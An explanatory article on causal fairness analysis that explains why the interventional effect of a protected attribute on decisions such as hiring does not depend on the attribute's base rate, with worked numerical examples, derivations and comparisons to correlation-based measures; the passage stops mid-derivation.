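# The interventional effect of a protected attribute as a measure of discrimination, and why it ignores the attribute's base rate

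## What does it mean to measure the effect of a protected attribute on a decision?

The interventional effect of a protected attribute is a measure of discrimination that comes from the statistical theory of cause and effect. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, that law or ethics forbids certain decisions to depend on. The effect is the difference in the rate of favourable decisions between two hypothetical versions of a population, one where everybody has the attribute and one where nobody does, with everything else running as it normally would. Researchers who study fairness in algorithms use it to examine hiring, lending and university admissions. Its size depends on how the attribute influences the decision and, under certain conditions, not on the attribute's base rate, which is the share of the population that has it.

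A hiring example shows why someone would want such a measure. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) imagine that a rejected applicant sues a firm for religious discrimination. In their simulated version, with 5,000 applicants, the firm hired every non-believer and no believers. The firm responds, truthfully in this example, that it considers only education and that educated people in this society are less often religious.

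The gap in hiring rates therefore shows only that religion and hiring are correlated in the records. If all of these applicants had been believers but their schooling had stayed the same, the firm would have hired the same people. A second firm that asks applicants about their religion and throws out the believers' forms would leave the same records if it had the same applicants. So nobody could tell from such records, however many there were, that the second firm discriminates on religion and the first does not.

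Yu, Park and Moon (2026) observe in *PopResume* that auditors often start by comparing selection rates between groups, and that this comparison doesn't show how a disparity arose, although legal liability depends on that. They built about 60,800 artificial résumés from US population statistics and estimated how changing an applicant's protected attribute would affect the scores that eight AI screening models gave.

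### Mechanisms, common causes and mediators

To say what would have happened to the same applicants with a different religion, an analyst needs an account of how the decision comes about. The usual form for it is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has four ingredients: the observed variables, a set of background variables that stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, a probability distribution over those background variables, and one mechanism for each observed variable. A mechanism is the rule, possibly random, by which a variable takes its value given its direct causes. For the firm above, the mechanisms might be these, with each U standing for background factors:

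- Education: Z = f_Z(U_Z)
- Religion: A = f_A(Z, U_A), where A=1 marks a believer
- Neighbourhood: M = f_M(A, Z, U_M), since believers tend to live near places of worship
- Decision: D = f_D(A, Z, M, U_D), where D=1 means that the firm hires the applicant

One complete setting of the background variables describes one applicant. Running the mechanisms in order gives that applicant's schooling, religion, address and result. The honest firm's rule is D = Z, so the other three inputs to its mechanism have no effect.

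A causal graph is the same model without the formulas. It has one point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, stress that an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero. The real assumptions are the missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct influence.

In this graph, education is a common cause, or confounder, because it correlates with religion and affects the decision but is not caused by religion. Despite the name, a common cause need not itself cause religion. Education and religion may correlate through something further back, such as family background. Neighbourhood is a mediator, a variable through which religion could affect the decision if the firm considered addresses. Plečko and Bareinboim provide a template for this sorting, called the standard fairness model. The analyst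 places every variable into one of four groups (attribute, common causes, mediators, outcome) and need not draw the arrows within each group.

### What it means to set the attribute

Pearl's notation do(A=a) stands for an operation on the model that replaces the mechanism that normally determines A with the constant a and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, this cuts all arrows leading into A and keeps those leading out of it. Under do(A=1), everyone in the example becomes a believer. More of them now live near a place of worship, because neighbourhood still depends on religion. Their schooling doesn't change, because religion is not one of its causes.

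Nobody proposes to convert the applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim say as much in a footnote: no one intends literally to set a protected attribute, and the operation serves to give a hypothetical comparison a definite meaning. (Whether it has a definite meaning for race or sex is a dispute of its own.) With the notation in place, the interventional effect is

Δ = P(D=1 | do(A=1)) − P(D=1 | do(A=0)),

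also known as the total effect or the average causal effect. The plain difference in selection rates is

observed disparity = P(D=1 | A=1) − P(D=1 | A=0),

which the literature also knows as total variation or the statistical parity difference. A negative value of either means that the group with A=1 fares worse.

The formulas look alike but differ in who is compared with whom. D₁(u) and D₀(u) are the decisions that an applicant with background u would receive under do(A=1) and do(A=0). Δ is the average of D₁(u) − D₀(u) over all applicants, so each person is compared with themselves. The observed disparity compares believers with non-believers, who may differ in much besides religion. For the honest firm, Δ is exactly 0 while the observed disparity is −1. Zhang and Bareinboim estimated Δ at −0.014 from their simulated sample, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

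### An example with numbers

The firm that looks only at education is an extreme case. Suppose instead that 1,000 people apply to a firm that favours educated applicants and also marks believers down.

| | Believers (A=1) | Non-believers (A=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 50 hired of 100 (50%) | 240 hired of 400 (60%) |
| Lower education | 40 hired of 400 (10%) | 20 hired of 100 (20%) |
| All | 90 hired of 500 (18%) | 260 hired of 500 (52%) |

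The observed disparity is 0.18 − 0.52 = −0.34. At either level of education, however, being a believer lowers an applicant's chance of a favorable decision by only 10 percentage points.

To find Δ, set everyone's religion and keep everyone's education. Half of the 1,000 applicants have higher education. If education is the only common cause, then under do(A=1) the educated half would face a 50% hiring rate and the other half a 10% rate, which gives 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30. Under do(A=0) the rate would be 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40. So Δ = −0.10. In general,

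P(D=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ_z P(D=1 | A=a, Z=z) P(Z=z),

whereas the ordinary selection rate P(D=1 | A=a) weights the same terms by P(Z=z | A=a), the mix of education found within each group. Everything that separates the two measures comes from this change of weights. The sum for Δ also made no use of the fact that 500 of the 1,000 applicants were believers, which is a first hint of why the base rate does not matter to it.

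The remaining −0.24 is the spurious part, the share of the gap that arises because believers in this population have less schooling. Hence the identity

observed disparity = Δ + spurious part,

or here −0.34 = −0.10 − 0.24. Plečko and Bareinboim write the spurious part out as the gap between seeing and setting in each group:

spurious part = [P(D=1 | A=1) − P(D=1 | do(A=1))] − [P(D=1 | A=0) − P(D=1 | do(A=0))].

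With the numbers above, this is (0.18 − 0.30) − (0.52 − 0.40) = −0.24. The identity is trivial, since the interventional terms cancel. It is useful because the spurious part is zero if the attribute and the decision have no common cause, and the two measures then agree.

In Plečko and Bareinboim's model of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, men choose science departments with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5. Science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments 10%, whatever the applicant's sex. Women's admission rate is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14 lower than men's. Department is a mediator and sex and admission have no common cause, so Δ is also −0.14. Δ would be the same if the university ignored department and lowered women's admission rate by 14 percentage points because of their sex. The measure distinguishes causal influence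 from association, but it combines the effects along all causal paths, so separating direct from indirect effects requires other tools.

A common cause can also hide an effect. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, construct a system that decides which teachers to fire, where the sensitive attribute is whether a teacher's class started the year with strong or weak pupils. The school's neighbourhood affects both the pupils' level and the firing decision. Teachers of strong and weak classes lose their jobs at the same rate, 5.8%, so an auditor who compared only firing rates would find no disparity. But the firing rate would be 13% if every teacher had a weak class and about 4.4% if every teacher had a strong one. The system is harsh on teachers of weak classes in rich neighbourhoods, and the data contain few such teachers.

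### The answer depends on the model

The split between Δ and the spurious part depends on correctly sorting variables into common causes and mediators. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) unintentionally demonstrate this in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, using US census data on sex and income. In one analysis, they treat education as the common cause and weekly hours as the mediator. The probability of a low income is then about 19 points higher for women than for men, and most of that difference is classified as causal. In another analysis, they treat family relationship and native country as the common causes, and hours and occupation as the mediators. The observed gap is then 0.1736, with a total effect of 0.0053 and a spurious part of 0.1683, or 97% of the gap. Berarducci and colleagues interpret this as showing no substantial discrimination.

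That reading is unreliable because the relationship variable in this dataset includes the values "husband" and "wife", and a person's sex determines which of the two applies. A variable that the attribute helps determine cannot be a common cause in the sense above. Treating relationship as a common cause therefore counts a possible effect of sex as spurious by assumption.

Two careful people can also calculate different values of Δ without making an arithmetical mistake, because Δ is a property of mechanisms and they may hold different beliefs about those mechanisms. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) gives two observers different causal models of the same approval problem. At an approval threshold of 0.70, setting everyone to female rather than male changes the approval rate by −0.450 under one observer's model and by +0.097 under the other's, which has no direct arrow from sex to the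 outcome.

### Zero effect as a test of fairness

If Δ measures discrimination, then Δ = 0 is the obvious test for its absence. Plečko and Bareinboim call a decision "TE-fair" if its total effect is zero. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose asking whether the protected attribute has a causal effect on a decision instead of asking whether the decision is discriminatory. Their criterion, "fair on average causal effect" or FACE, compares potential outcomes, the decisions that one person would receive under each value of the attribute. A rule satisfies FACE if the difference between the two, averaged over the population, is zero. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same condition as Δ = 0.

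*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) states the requirement for predictions rather than decisions, as P(Ŷ | do(A=a)) = P(Ŷ | do(A=a′)), where Ŷ is the prediction. It credits the idea to *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), which also has a version for proxies, in which the distribution of the prediction must stay the same whatever value one sets for a chosen proxy for the attribute. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) has a more permissive criterion, in which the analyst intervenes both on the attribute and on features that the employer may legitimately use, such as a strength test for a physically demanding job. This criterion can hold when Δ is far from zero, so it should not share a name with the stricter requirement, though both are sometimes called "interventional fairness".

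These researchers disagree on whether a zero effect is enough to rule out discrimination. Zhang and Bareinboim count the spurious part as a kind of discrimination too, and point to redlining, in which lenders deny services at different rates in areas of different racial composition. Loftus and colleagues would not call a decision unfair if it shares a common cause with the attribute but the attribute does not influence it. They argue that anyone who objects to the use of that common cause should declare it a protected attribute too. Their position has the advantage that Δ keeps a single meaning and the objector has to say which variable is the problem.

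Another worry is that Δ is an average over the population, so it can be zero when harm to some people cancels favours to others. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sets a stricter standard for individuals. Given what is known about a person, the distribution of the decision must be the same as it would have been if that person's attribute had been different.

Opposite effects can cancel completely. Loftus and colleagues describe a rule under which half the population gets the favourable decision only with A=1 and the other half only with A=0. Changing the attribute would flip every person's result, yet Δ is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim give a more realistic example, in which a start-up is 20 percentage points less likely to hire younger women than younger men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. With equal numbers of younger and older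 applicants, Δ is zero, and in their model the observed disparity is zero as well. A nonzero Δ is therefore good evidence that the attribute matters to the decision, provided the model is right, but a Δ of zero is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### How researchers came to causal measures

The idea of judging discrimination by a causal effect is older than the literature on algorithms. Zhang and Bareinboim trace the total effect as a fairness criterion to a 2004 report of the US National Research Council. A dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, brought the idea into computer science. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a given score meant the same probability of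 reoffending in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict was unavoidable. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, people who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or if the two groups reoffend at the same rate. A short calculation shows why. Let r be a group's rate of reoffending, and let x and y be the average scores of those who do not reoffend and those who do. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to r, so (1 − r)x + ry = r. If x and y are the same in both groups but r differs, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. (Kleinberg and colleagues call r the group's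 "base rate". Here r is an outcome rate, and "base rate" always means a group's share of the population.)

Several groups of researchers turned to causal definitions within about a year. Khademi and colleagues later attributed much of the trouble to the statistical criteria using only the joint distribution of the recorded variables, which is also why the two firms at the outset could not be told apart. Kusner and colleagues questioned whether a score should be judged by its agreement with the outcome it predicts. The protected attribute may itself be a cause of that outcome, for instance because prejudice has kept people out of work and so made them default on loans. Agreement with the outcome is then a poor standard of fairness, and it matters less that two ways of measuring the agreement conflict.

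The theorem does not apply to Δ, because Δ does not depend on whether a prediction comes true. Using Δ requires a causal model, which the statistical criteria do not need, and many researchers still prefer to avoid one. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on an article by Cheng, notes that the article lists causal fairness among promising future directions but mainly covers definitions based on association.

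## Why does the effect stay the same when the group is larger or smaller?

In a causal model, the base rate is determined by the mix of common causes in the population and the mechanism that determines who has the attribute. An intervention on the attribute deletes that mechanism and leaves the mix of common causes unchanged. The effect Δ therefore stays the same when a group grows or shrinks through that mechanism alone, but it may change when the mix of common causes changes too. Real groups change size in both ways. A town may have few believers because few of its people took up religion, or because believers moved away, which can change the mix of common causes. Δ can therefore differ between two such towns even if the same firm does all the hiring by the same rule.

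### When the attribute and the decision have no common cause

In the Berkeley model of Plečko and Bareinboim, where sex and admission have no common cause, the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women. Neither figure depends on how many women apply. If women are half of the applicants, the university admits 52% of all applicants, and if they are a tenth, it admits 57.6%. In both cases, women's admission rate is 14 points below men's.

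Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), derives the general result in a few lines. Write the decision as D = f(A, U), where U stands for everything else that bears on it, and suppose that U is independent of A. Setting the attribute gives

P(D=1 | do(A=a)) = P(f(a, U)=1),

and observing it gives

P(D=1 | A=a) = P(f(a, U)=1 | A=a) = P(f(a, U)=1).

The last step holds because a person's attribute carries no information about their U. The two results are identical, so Δ equals the observed disparity, and both depend only on the rule f and the distribution of U. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) draws the same conclusion for tests of fairness. If nothing in the graph causes the attribute, requiring the same predictions under do(A=0) and do(A=1) is the same as requiring equal selection rates, which is called demographic parity.

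The overall rate of favourable decisions does move with p. If r₁ and r₀ are the selection rates of the two groups, then

P(D=1) = r₀ + p(r₁ − r₀).

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) uses this identity to show that a rule satisfies demographic parity exactly when changing the sizes of the groups doesn't change its overall selection rate. Plotted against p, the overall selection rate is a straight line whose slope is the observed disparity. Changing the base rate moves the point along this line but leaves the slope the same. Without a common cause, the slope also equals Δ.

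### The factor that drops out

With a common cause in the model, the two measures part and the argument needs one more step. Multiplying one factor for each mechanism gives the joint distribution of education, religion, neighbourhood and hiring:

P(z, a, m, d) = P(z) P(a | z) P(m | a, z) P(d | a, m, z).

The second factor, P(a | z), describes how common believers are at each level of education. Under do(A=a) the analyst chooses the value of A, so this factor goes, and the others stay as they were:

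P(z, m, d | do(a)) = P(z) P(m | a, z) P(d | a, m, z).

This is the truncated factorisation. It requires that Z contain every common cause of the attribute and the decision. Adding up over the levels of education and the neighbourhoods leaves the rate that Δ needs:

P(d | do(a)) = Σ_{z,m} P(z) P(m | a, z) P(d | a, m, z).

Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994) describes the step as removing one term from the product. The epidemiologist James Robins had an equivalent formula in 1987. Spirtes and colleagues published a more general version in 1993 and reported that the statistician Stephen Fienberg had independently conjectured it in a seminar in 1991.

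Two populations can have the same P(z), P(m | a, z) and P(d | a, m, z) but different P(a | z). Their base rates, p = Σ_z P(A=1 | z) P(z), may then be as far apart as 1% and 99%. Δ is still the same in both, because every factor in the formula for P(d | do(a)) is the same.

Pearl also writes the truncated formula as a division of the joint distribution by P(a | z), which cancels that factor. In a set of records, this means counting each person 1/P(a | z) times. In the hiring table of the previous section, 100 of the 500 educated applicants are believers, and the firm hires 50 of them. Each educated believer counts five times, so the 50 hires become 250 out of 500. If there were only 50 educated believers, the firm would hire 25 at the same rate, and each would count ten times, which again makes 250 out of 500. A smaller group has fewer hires, but each counts for proportionally more, so the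 weighted hiring rate stays the same.

If one sums over the neighbourhoods, this becomes the formula behind the hiring table, and the effect is

Δ = Σ_z τ(z) P(z), where τ(z) = P(D=1 | A=1, z) − P(D=1 | A=0, z).

Here τ(z) is the effect of the attribute among people at one level of the common cause, education. Δ averages these effects over the distribution of education in the whole population, regardless of who is a believer.

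### Why the other mechanisms should stay put

The proof assumes that the neighbourhood and hiring mechanisms stay the same while the mechanism for religion changes. This assumption comes from a principle about causes, the independence of mechanisms, and probability theory does not guarantee it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states the principle as the idea that a system consists of autonomous modules, so that changing one does not change the others and knowing one provides no information about the others. Pearl credits the idea of autonomous equations to the economists Herbert Simon and Tjalling Koopmans, who both wrote about it in 1953. He adds that in a linear equation, the coefficient of a cause X keeps its meaning as an effect "regardless of how X is actually selected".

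The principle gives cause and effect different roles. *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020) points out that one can write the joint distribution of two variables as P(cause) P(effect | cause) or as P(effect) P(cause | effect). The two factors of the first product can change separately from one population to another, while those of the second usually change together.

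In the Berkeley example, when women drop from half of the applicants to a tenth, their admission rate, which is the probability of the effect given the cause, remains 45%. Their share of the admitted students, which is the probability of the cause given the effect, falls from 43% to 8%, although the university treats applicants the same way as before. An auditor who looks only at current employees or students sees this second probability, which depends heavily on the base rate.

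Whether the principle holds in a particular case is an empirical question. It is plausible for a single firm in a large town, since people don't choose their religion based on that firm's scoring rule, and the rule needn't depend on how many believers live in the town. It is less plausible for an employer who becomes more tolerant as they meet more believers.

### Two ways to halve a group

A change to one number in the earlier hiring table provides a harder test. Suppose that the firm now hires 40% of less educated non-believers instead of 20%, and everything else remains the same. Belief then lowers an applicant's chance by 30 points with lower education (from 40% to 10%) and by 10 points with higher education (from 60% to 50%). Let Z=1 stand for lower education. Half of the 1,000 applicants have Z=1. Believers make up 80% of them and 20% of the others, so

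p = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50,

Δ = 0.5 × (−0.30) + 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.20.

The number of believers could halve in two ways. In the first, half of the believers at each level of education lose their faith but stay in town. In the second, half of the believers move away, and the same number of non-believers, with the education typical of non-believers, move in.

| | Original town | Half lose their faith | Half move away |
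|---|---|---|---|
| Believers with lower / higher education | 400 / 100 | 200 / 50 | 200 / 50 |
| Non-believers with lower / higher education | 100 / 400 | 300 / 450 | 150 / 600 |
| Base rate p | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share with lower education | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Interventional effect Δ | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Effect among believers | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Effect among non-believers | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
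| Observed disparity | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.38 |

Loss of faith halves P(A=1 | Z), from 0.8 to 0.4 and from 0.2 to 0.1. Nobody's schooling changes, and Δ stays at −0.20, as the proof requires. Migration doesn't change schooling within each group, but it raises the share of non-believers, who have more schooling, so the town as a whole becomes better educated. Only 35% of applicants now have lower education, so Δ = 0.35 × (−0.30) + 0.65 × (−0.10) = −0.17. The firm's rule is the same in all three columns.

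The proof applies only if P(z) stays fixed, so the migration column doesn't contradict it. Migration changes two factors in the factorisation. P(Z=1) falls from 0.50 to 0.35, and P(A=1 | Z) falls from 0.8 to about 0.57 among the less educated and from 0.2 to about 0.08 among the rest. A change in who belongs to the population will often change both factors, whereas a change in how people come to have the attribute can change P(A | Z) alone.

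The observed disparity does the opposite. It stays at −0.38 under migration, since both groups keep their schooling and therefore their selection rates. It shrinks to −0.34 when believers lose their faith, because the former believers bring their lower schooling into the comparison group. So describing either measure as "independent of the base rate" is incomplete without saying what stays fixed while the base rate changes.

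Researchers often don't say which kind of change they mean. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines "demographic shift" as a change in the distribution of the sensitive attribute between two populations, and both halvings fit that definition. The resampling in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* is the migration kind, because it changes group sizes but keeps each group's selection rate. A rule that passes this test has an observed disparity of zero, but its Δ may be far from zero.

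The teacher-firing example of Makhlouf and colleagues has that combination, and its equal firing rates depend on how many weak classes there are in each neighbourhood. If half of them became strong, in rich and poor neighbourhoods alike, the rate for teachers of strong classes would drop from 5.8% to 4.85% and a disparity of about one point would appear. Δ would not move. (Anyone who repeats this calculation should know that the survey's printed formula for the firing rates uses P(A | C), the make-up of each neighbourhood, where it needs P(C | A), the neighbourhoods in which each group works. The two happen to be equal in the original numbers, but after the change the printed formula would give 2.9% instead of 5.8% for teachers of weak classes.)

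### Averages over different people

The table's rows for believers and non-believers show the effect within each group. The effect among believers compares how the firm treats believers with how it would treat the same people if they were not believers. Khademi and colleagues base a second criterion on this effect, "fair on average causal effect on the treated" (FACT), which a rule satisfies if the effect among members of the protected group is zero. In the original town, four in five believers have lower education, so the effect among believers is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × (−0.10) = −0.26. For non-believers the proportions are reversed, which gives −0.14.

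Call these two effects τ₁ and τ₀. The population's mix of education is the weighted average of the mixes in the two groups, P(z) = p P(z | A=1) + (1 − p) P(z | A=0). Multiplying by τ(z) and adding up gives

Δ = p τ₁ + (1 − p) τ₀.

This formula is consistent with the proof even though it contains p, because τ₀ can change when p does. When 250 believers lose their faith, they join the non-believers, but the effect belief would have on each of them in the job market stays the same, at −26 points on average. The 500 original non-believers average −14 points, so the average for all 750 non-believers is now −(500 × 14 + 250 × 26) / 750 = −18 points. The new total is 0.25 × (−0.26) + 0.75 × (−0.18) = −0.20. Under migration, people whom belief harms more leave town and people whom it would harm less arrive, so both group averages stay the same and only their weights change.

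The effect among believers is −0.26 in every column because the share of believers fell by the same proportion at both levels of education, which left the believers' mix of schooling unchanged. If the share had instead fallen from 0.8 to 0.45 among the less educated and from 0.2 to 0.05 among the rest, p would still be 0.25 and Δ still −0.20, but the effect would be −0.28 among believers and about −0.17 among non-believers.

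All of these distinctions disappear if the attribute has the same effect at every level of the common cause, or if the groups have the same mix of common causes. The hiring table in the previous section is an example of the first case. Belief lowered the hiring rate by 10 points at both levels of education, so τ₁, τ₀ and Δ were all −0.10 and neither kind of halving would have changed them.

Khademi and colleagues used records of police stops in New York in 2014 to estimate both averages for the effect of race on arrest after a stop. Averaged over everyone, being Black-Hispanic rather than white multiplied the odds of arrest by about 1.31, a statistically significant effect. Averaged over Black-Hispanic men only, the estimates ranged from 1.05 to 1.38 depending on the matching method, and none was significant. The researchers suggest that the results differ because the two measures average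 over different people.

The formula shows that this can happen, but these data are weak evidence that it did. With the matching method they rated best, the estimate on the log-odds scale was 0.155 for Black-Hispanic men, with a standard error of 0.171, and 0.273 for everyone. The two estimates differ by less than that standard error. Two effects of the same size can easily produce one significant and one insignificant result.

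### Regression reverses the weights

Many auditors would estimate the effect with a regression of the decision on the attribute, with an indicator for each level of the common cause. Even with unlimited data and every common cause included, the coefficient from such a regression need not equal Δ. Write e(z) for P(A=1 | z). The coefficient is

β = Σ_z P(z) e(z)(1 − e(z)) τ(z) / Σ_z P(z) e(z)(1 − e(z)),

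a result that *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) attributes to the economist Joshua Angrist. The formula brings back P(a | z), the factor that the intervention removed. Levels of education where believers and non-believers are equally common count most, and levels where nearly everyone belongs to one group count little.

In the original town, e(1 − e) is 0.16 at both levels of education, so β is −0.20, which equals Δ. After half of the believers lose their faith, e(1 − e) is 0.24 among the less educated and 0.09 among the more educated, and β becomes −0.245. An auditor who tracked β over the years would conclude that discrimination had grown by more than a fifth, although neither the firm's rule nor anyone's schooling had changed.

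We can also write β as a weighted average of τ₁ and τ₀, with a weight of 0.82 on the effect among believers, although they are only a quarter of the applicants. *Who Is the Regression About?* has an example with job postings, of which 13% are for remote work. The regression puts a weight of 0.81 on the effect for remote postings, so its estimate is 0.150, close to the effect of 0.140 for those postings and far from the 0.214 for the others. Weighting by the groups' actual shares would give about 0.20.

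The regression coefficient can even have the opposite sign from the average effect. *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (2018) re-examines a US job programme whose participants made up only about 1% of the data. The regression estimate was a gain of $794 in yearly earnings. Separate estimates for the two groups were a gain of $796 for participants and a loss of $4,996 for everyone else, so the average effect over the whole sample would have been a loss of about $4,930. For a programme aimed at disadvantaged people, the effect on participants may be the one that matters, and the regression came close to it. The coefficient is misleading when an analyst presents it as the average effect in the population, or compares the coefficients of two populations with different base rates.

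### Comparing two towns

Suppose an auditor finds Δ = −0.20 in one town and Δ = −0.17 in another. If these are the first and last columns of the table, employers in both towns follow the same rule, so the difference does not come from their behavior. The auditor should compare the effects at each level of the common cause, which are −0.30 and −0.10 in both towns. These effects depend only on what happens after a person has the attribute, not on the number of believers or the town's schooling.

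An auditor who needs a single number can average each town's effects over the same reference mix of education. With half of the applicants at each level, the average is −0.20 in both towns. The auditor should report the reference mix, because it can determine which of two rules looks worse. For example, the effect of belief at a second firm might be −0.05 for applicants with lower education and −0.25 for those with higher education. This firm would discriminate less than the first under an even mix (−0.15 against −0.20), but more if only a fifth of applicants had lower education (−0.21 against −0.14).

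Causal effects in general depend on the mix of people in this way. Sprenger (2017) argues in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* that the strength of a cause is always relative to a context. For example, how much beer contributes to obesity depends on the drinkers' age, diet and way of life. He also argues that strength should not depend on how many patients a researcher assigns to each arm of a trial. Δ fits both claims because it contains P(z) but not P(a | z).

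Δ is the right quantity to compare if the towns have the same mix of common causes, or if the auditor wants to know the attribute's effect in each town as it is, including its mix of schooling. The effect among believers is a better measure of the average harm to members of the group, but it permits a fair comparison of employers only if believers have the same mix of schooling in both towns.

### What the result takes for granted

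The argument holds only if the mechanisms stay fixed and the decision about one person does not depend on another person's attribute. Statisticians call this second condition the absence of interference. Khademi and colleagues consider it plausible for their data but accept that it can fail elsewhere. It fails if a firm has a fixed number of jobs, because hiring one applicant then lowers the others' chances.

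The result holds even when the group has no members. In a town without believers, p is zero and the selection rate of believers is undefined, so the observed disparity is undefined too. The effect among believers is also undefined. But Δ still has a value, because the hiring mechanism is a rule for every possible input, including those that never occur. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) make this assumption explicit in *Quantifying Causal Influences* and note that nobody can use observational data to learn how a mechanism responds to inputs that never occur, even with a complete causal graph. With p = 0, the weighted average reduces to Δ = τ₀, the effect that belief would have on the people who live there.

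The same gap can occur in a town with many believers. If none of them has higher education, the records contain no cases for estimating P(D=1 | A=1, Z=0), which is required to calculate Δ. Analysts therefore usually assume positivity, which means that both values of the attribute occur at every level of the common cause. A handful of cases gives only an imprecise estimate. If there are none, the auditor has to get the missing probability from a source other than past decisions. For example, if the firm screens applicants with software, the auditor can enter an application from an educated believer and see what score it gets.

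## Which measures do depend on the base rate, and should a measure of discrimination do so?

Correlation, explained variance and mutual information all change with the base rate, even when every mechanism in the model stays the same. A group's share of all rejections and the number of people who miss out on a job or a loan because of their attribute also change with it. Whether a measure of discrimination should change with the base rate depends on what the measure is for. How badly an employer treats each member of a group doesn't depend on how many members there are, but the total harm grows with their number.

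### One firm in three towns

Suppose a firm hires 30% of believers and 50% of non-believers, and that religion and hiring have no common cause. Δ then equals the observed disparity, −0.20. The firm follows the same rule in three towns, where believers make up half, a tenth and a hundredth of the applicants.

| Measure | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in hiring rates (here equal to Δ) | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
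| Ratio of hiring rates | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Channel capacity (bits) | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Covariance | −0.050 | −0.018 | −0.002 |
| "Galton" measure | −0.200 | −0.072 | −0.008 |
| Correlation | −0.204 | −0.120 | −0.040 |
| Share of variance explained | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.0012 |
| Suppes's measure | −0.100 | −0.180 | −0.198 |
| Jobs lost per 1,000 applicants | 100 | 20 | 2 |
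| Believers' share of rejected applicants | 58% | 13% | 1.4% |

The number of jobs lost is 1,000 × p × 0.20, which is how many more believers the firm would have hired at the non-believers' rate.

Like Δ, the plain difference in hiring rates does not depend on the base rate here, so a measure can have this property without being causal. If 30% of believers and 50% of non-believers in each town had higher education, the honest firm from the first section, which considers only education, would also show the same gap of −0.20 in every town, although its Δ is 0.

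A measure can be causal and still depend on the base rate. The number of lost jobs is causal because it is based on the difference between believers' prospects and what they would have been without the belief, and it falls from 100 to 2 across the table.

### Why the other rows change

Three of the table's rows come from a debate among philosophers about how to measure the strength of a cause. Sprenger compares several proposals, using labels from *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength* (2011), a survey by Fitelson and Hitchcock. In the notation used here, three of them are

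- Eells: P(D=1 | A=1) − P(D=1 | A=0)
- Suppes: P(D=1 | A=1) − P(D=1)
- "Galton": 4p(1 − p) [P(D=1 | A=1) − P(D=1 | A=0)]

Sprenger evaluates all of them in the distribution that results from an intervention on the cause, which makes the Eells measure identical to Δ.

The "Galton" measure is four times the covariance. To see where its factor p(1 − p) comes from, write r₁ and r₀ for the hiring rates of believers and non-believers. The covariance of two yes-or-no variables is the probability that both are 1 minus the product of their separate probabilities, so

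Cov(A, D) = p r₁ − p [p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀] = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the attribute, and it is largest when the groups are equal in size. Dividing the covariance by it gives back the difference in hiring rates, which is the slope in a simple regression of the decision on the attribute. The correlation instead divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both variables. If q is the overall hiring rate, the result is

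correlation = (r₁ − r₀) √[p(1 − p) / q(1 − q)].

Across the three towns, q(1 − q) barely changes, from 0.24 to 0.25, while p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. The correlation therefore drops to a fifth of what it was. A regression slope and a correlation computed from the same records can give very different impressions of how a firm treats a small group.

The variance of the decisions is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' averages, which equals p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)². The square of the correlation is the between-group share of the total, often called the share of variance explained. In the third town this share is 0.16%, so a consultant could truthfully report that religion explains 0.16% of the variation in hiring, although being a believer lowers an applicant's chance of being hired by 20 percentage points. *Pearson's Wrong Turning* (2022) traces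 this kind of mismatch to the statistician Karl Pearson, who deliberately designed measures of association that make no reference to causes. Researchers now routinely use those measures to judge how effective a cause is.

Suppes's measure moves in the other direction. Substituting the overall hiring rate into its formula gives

P(D=1 | A=1) − P(D=1) = (1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

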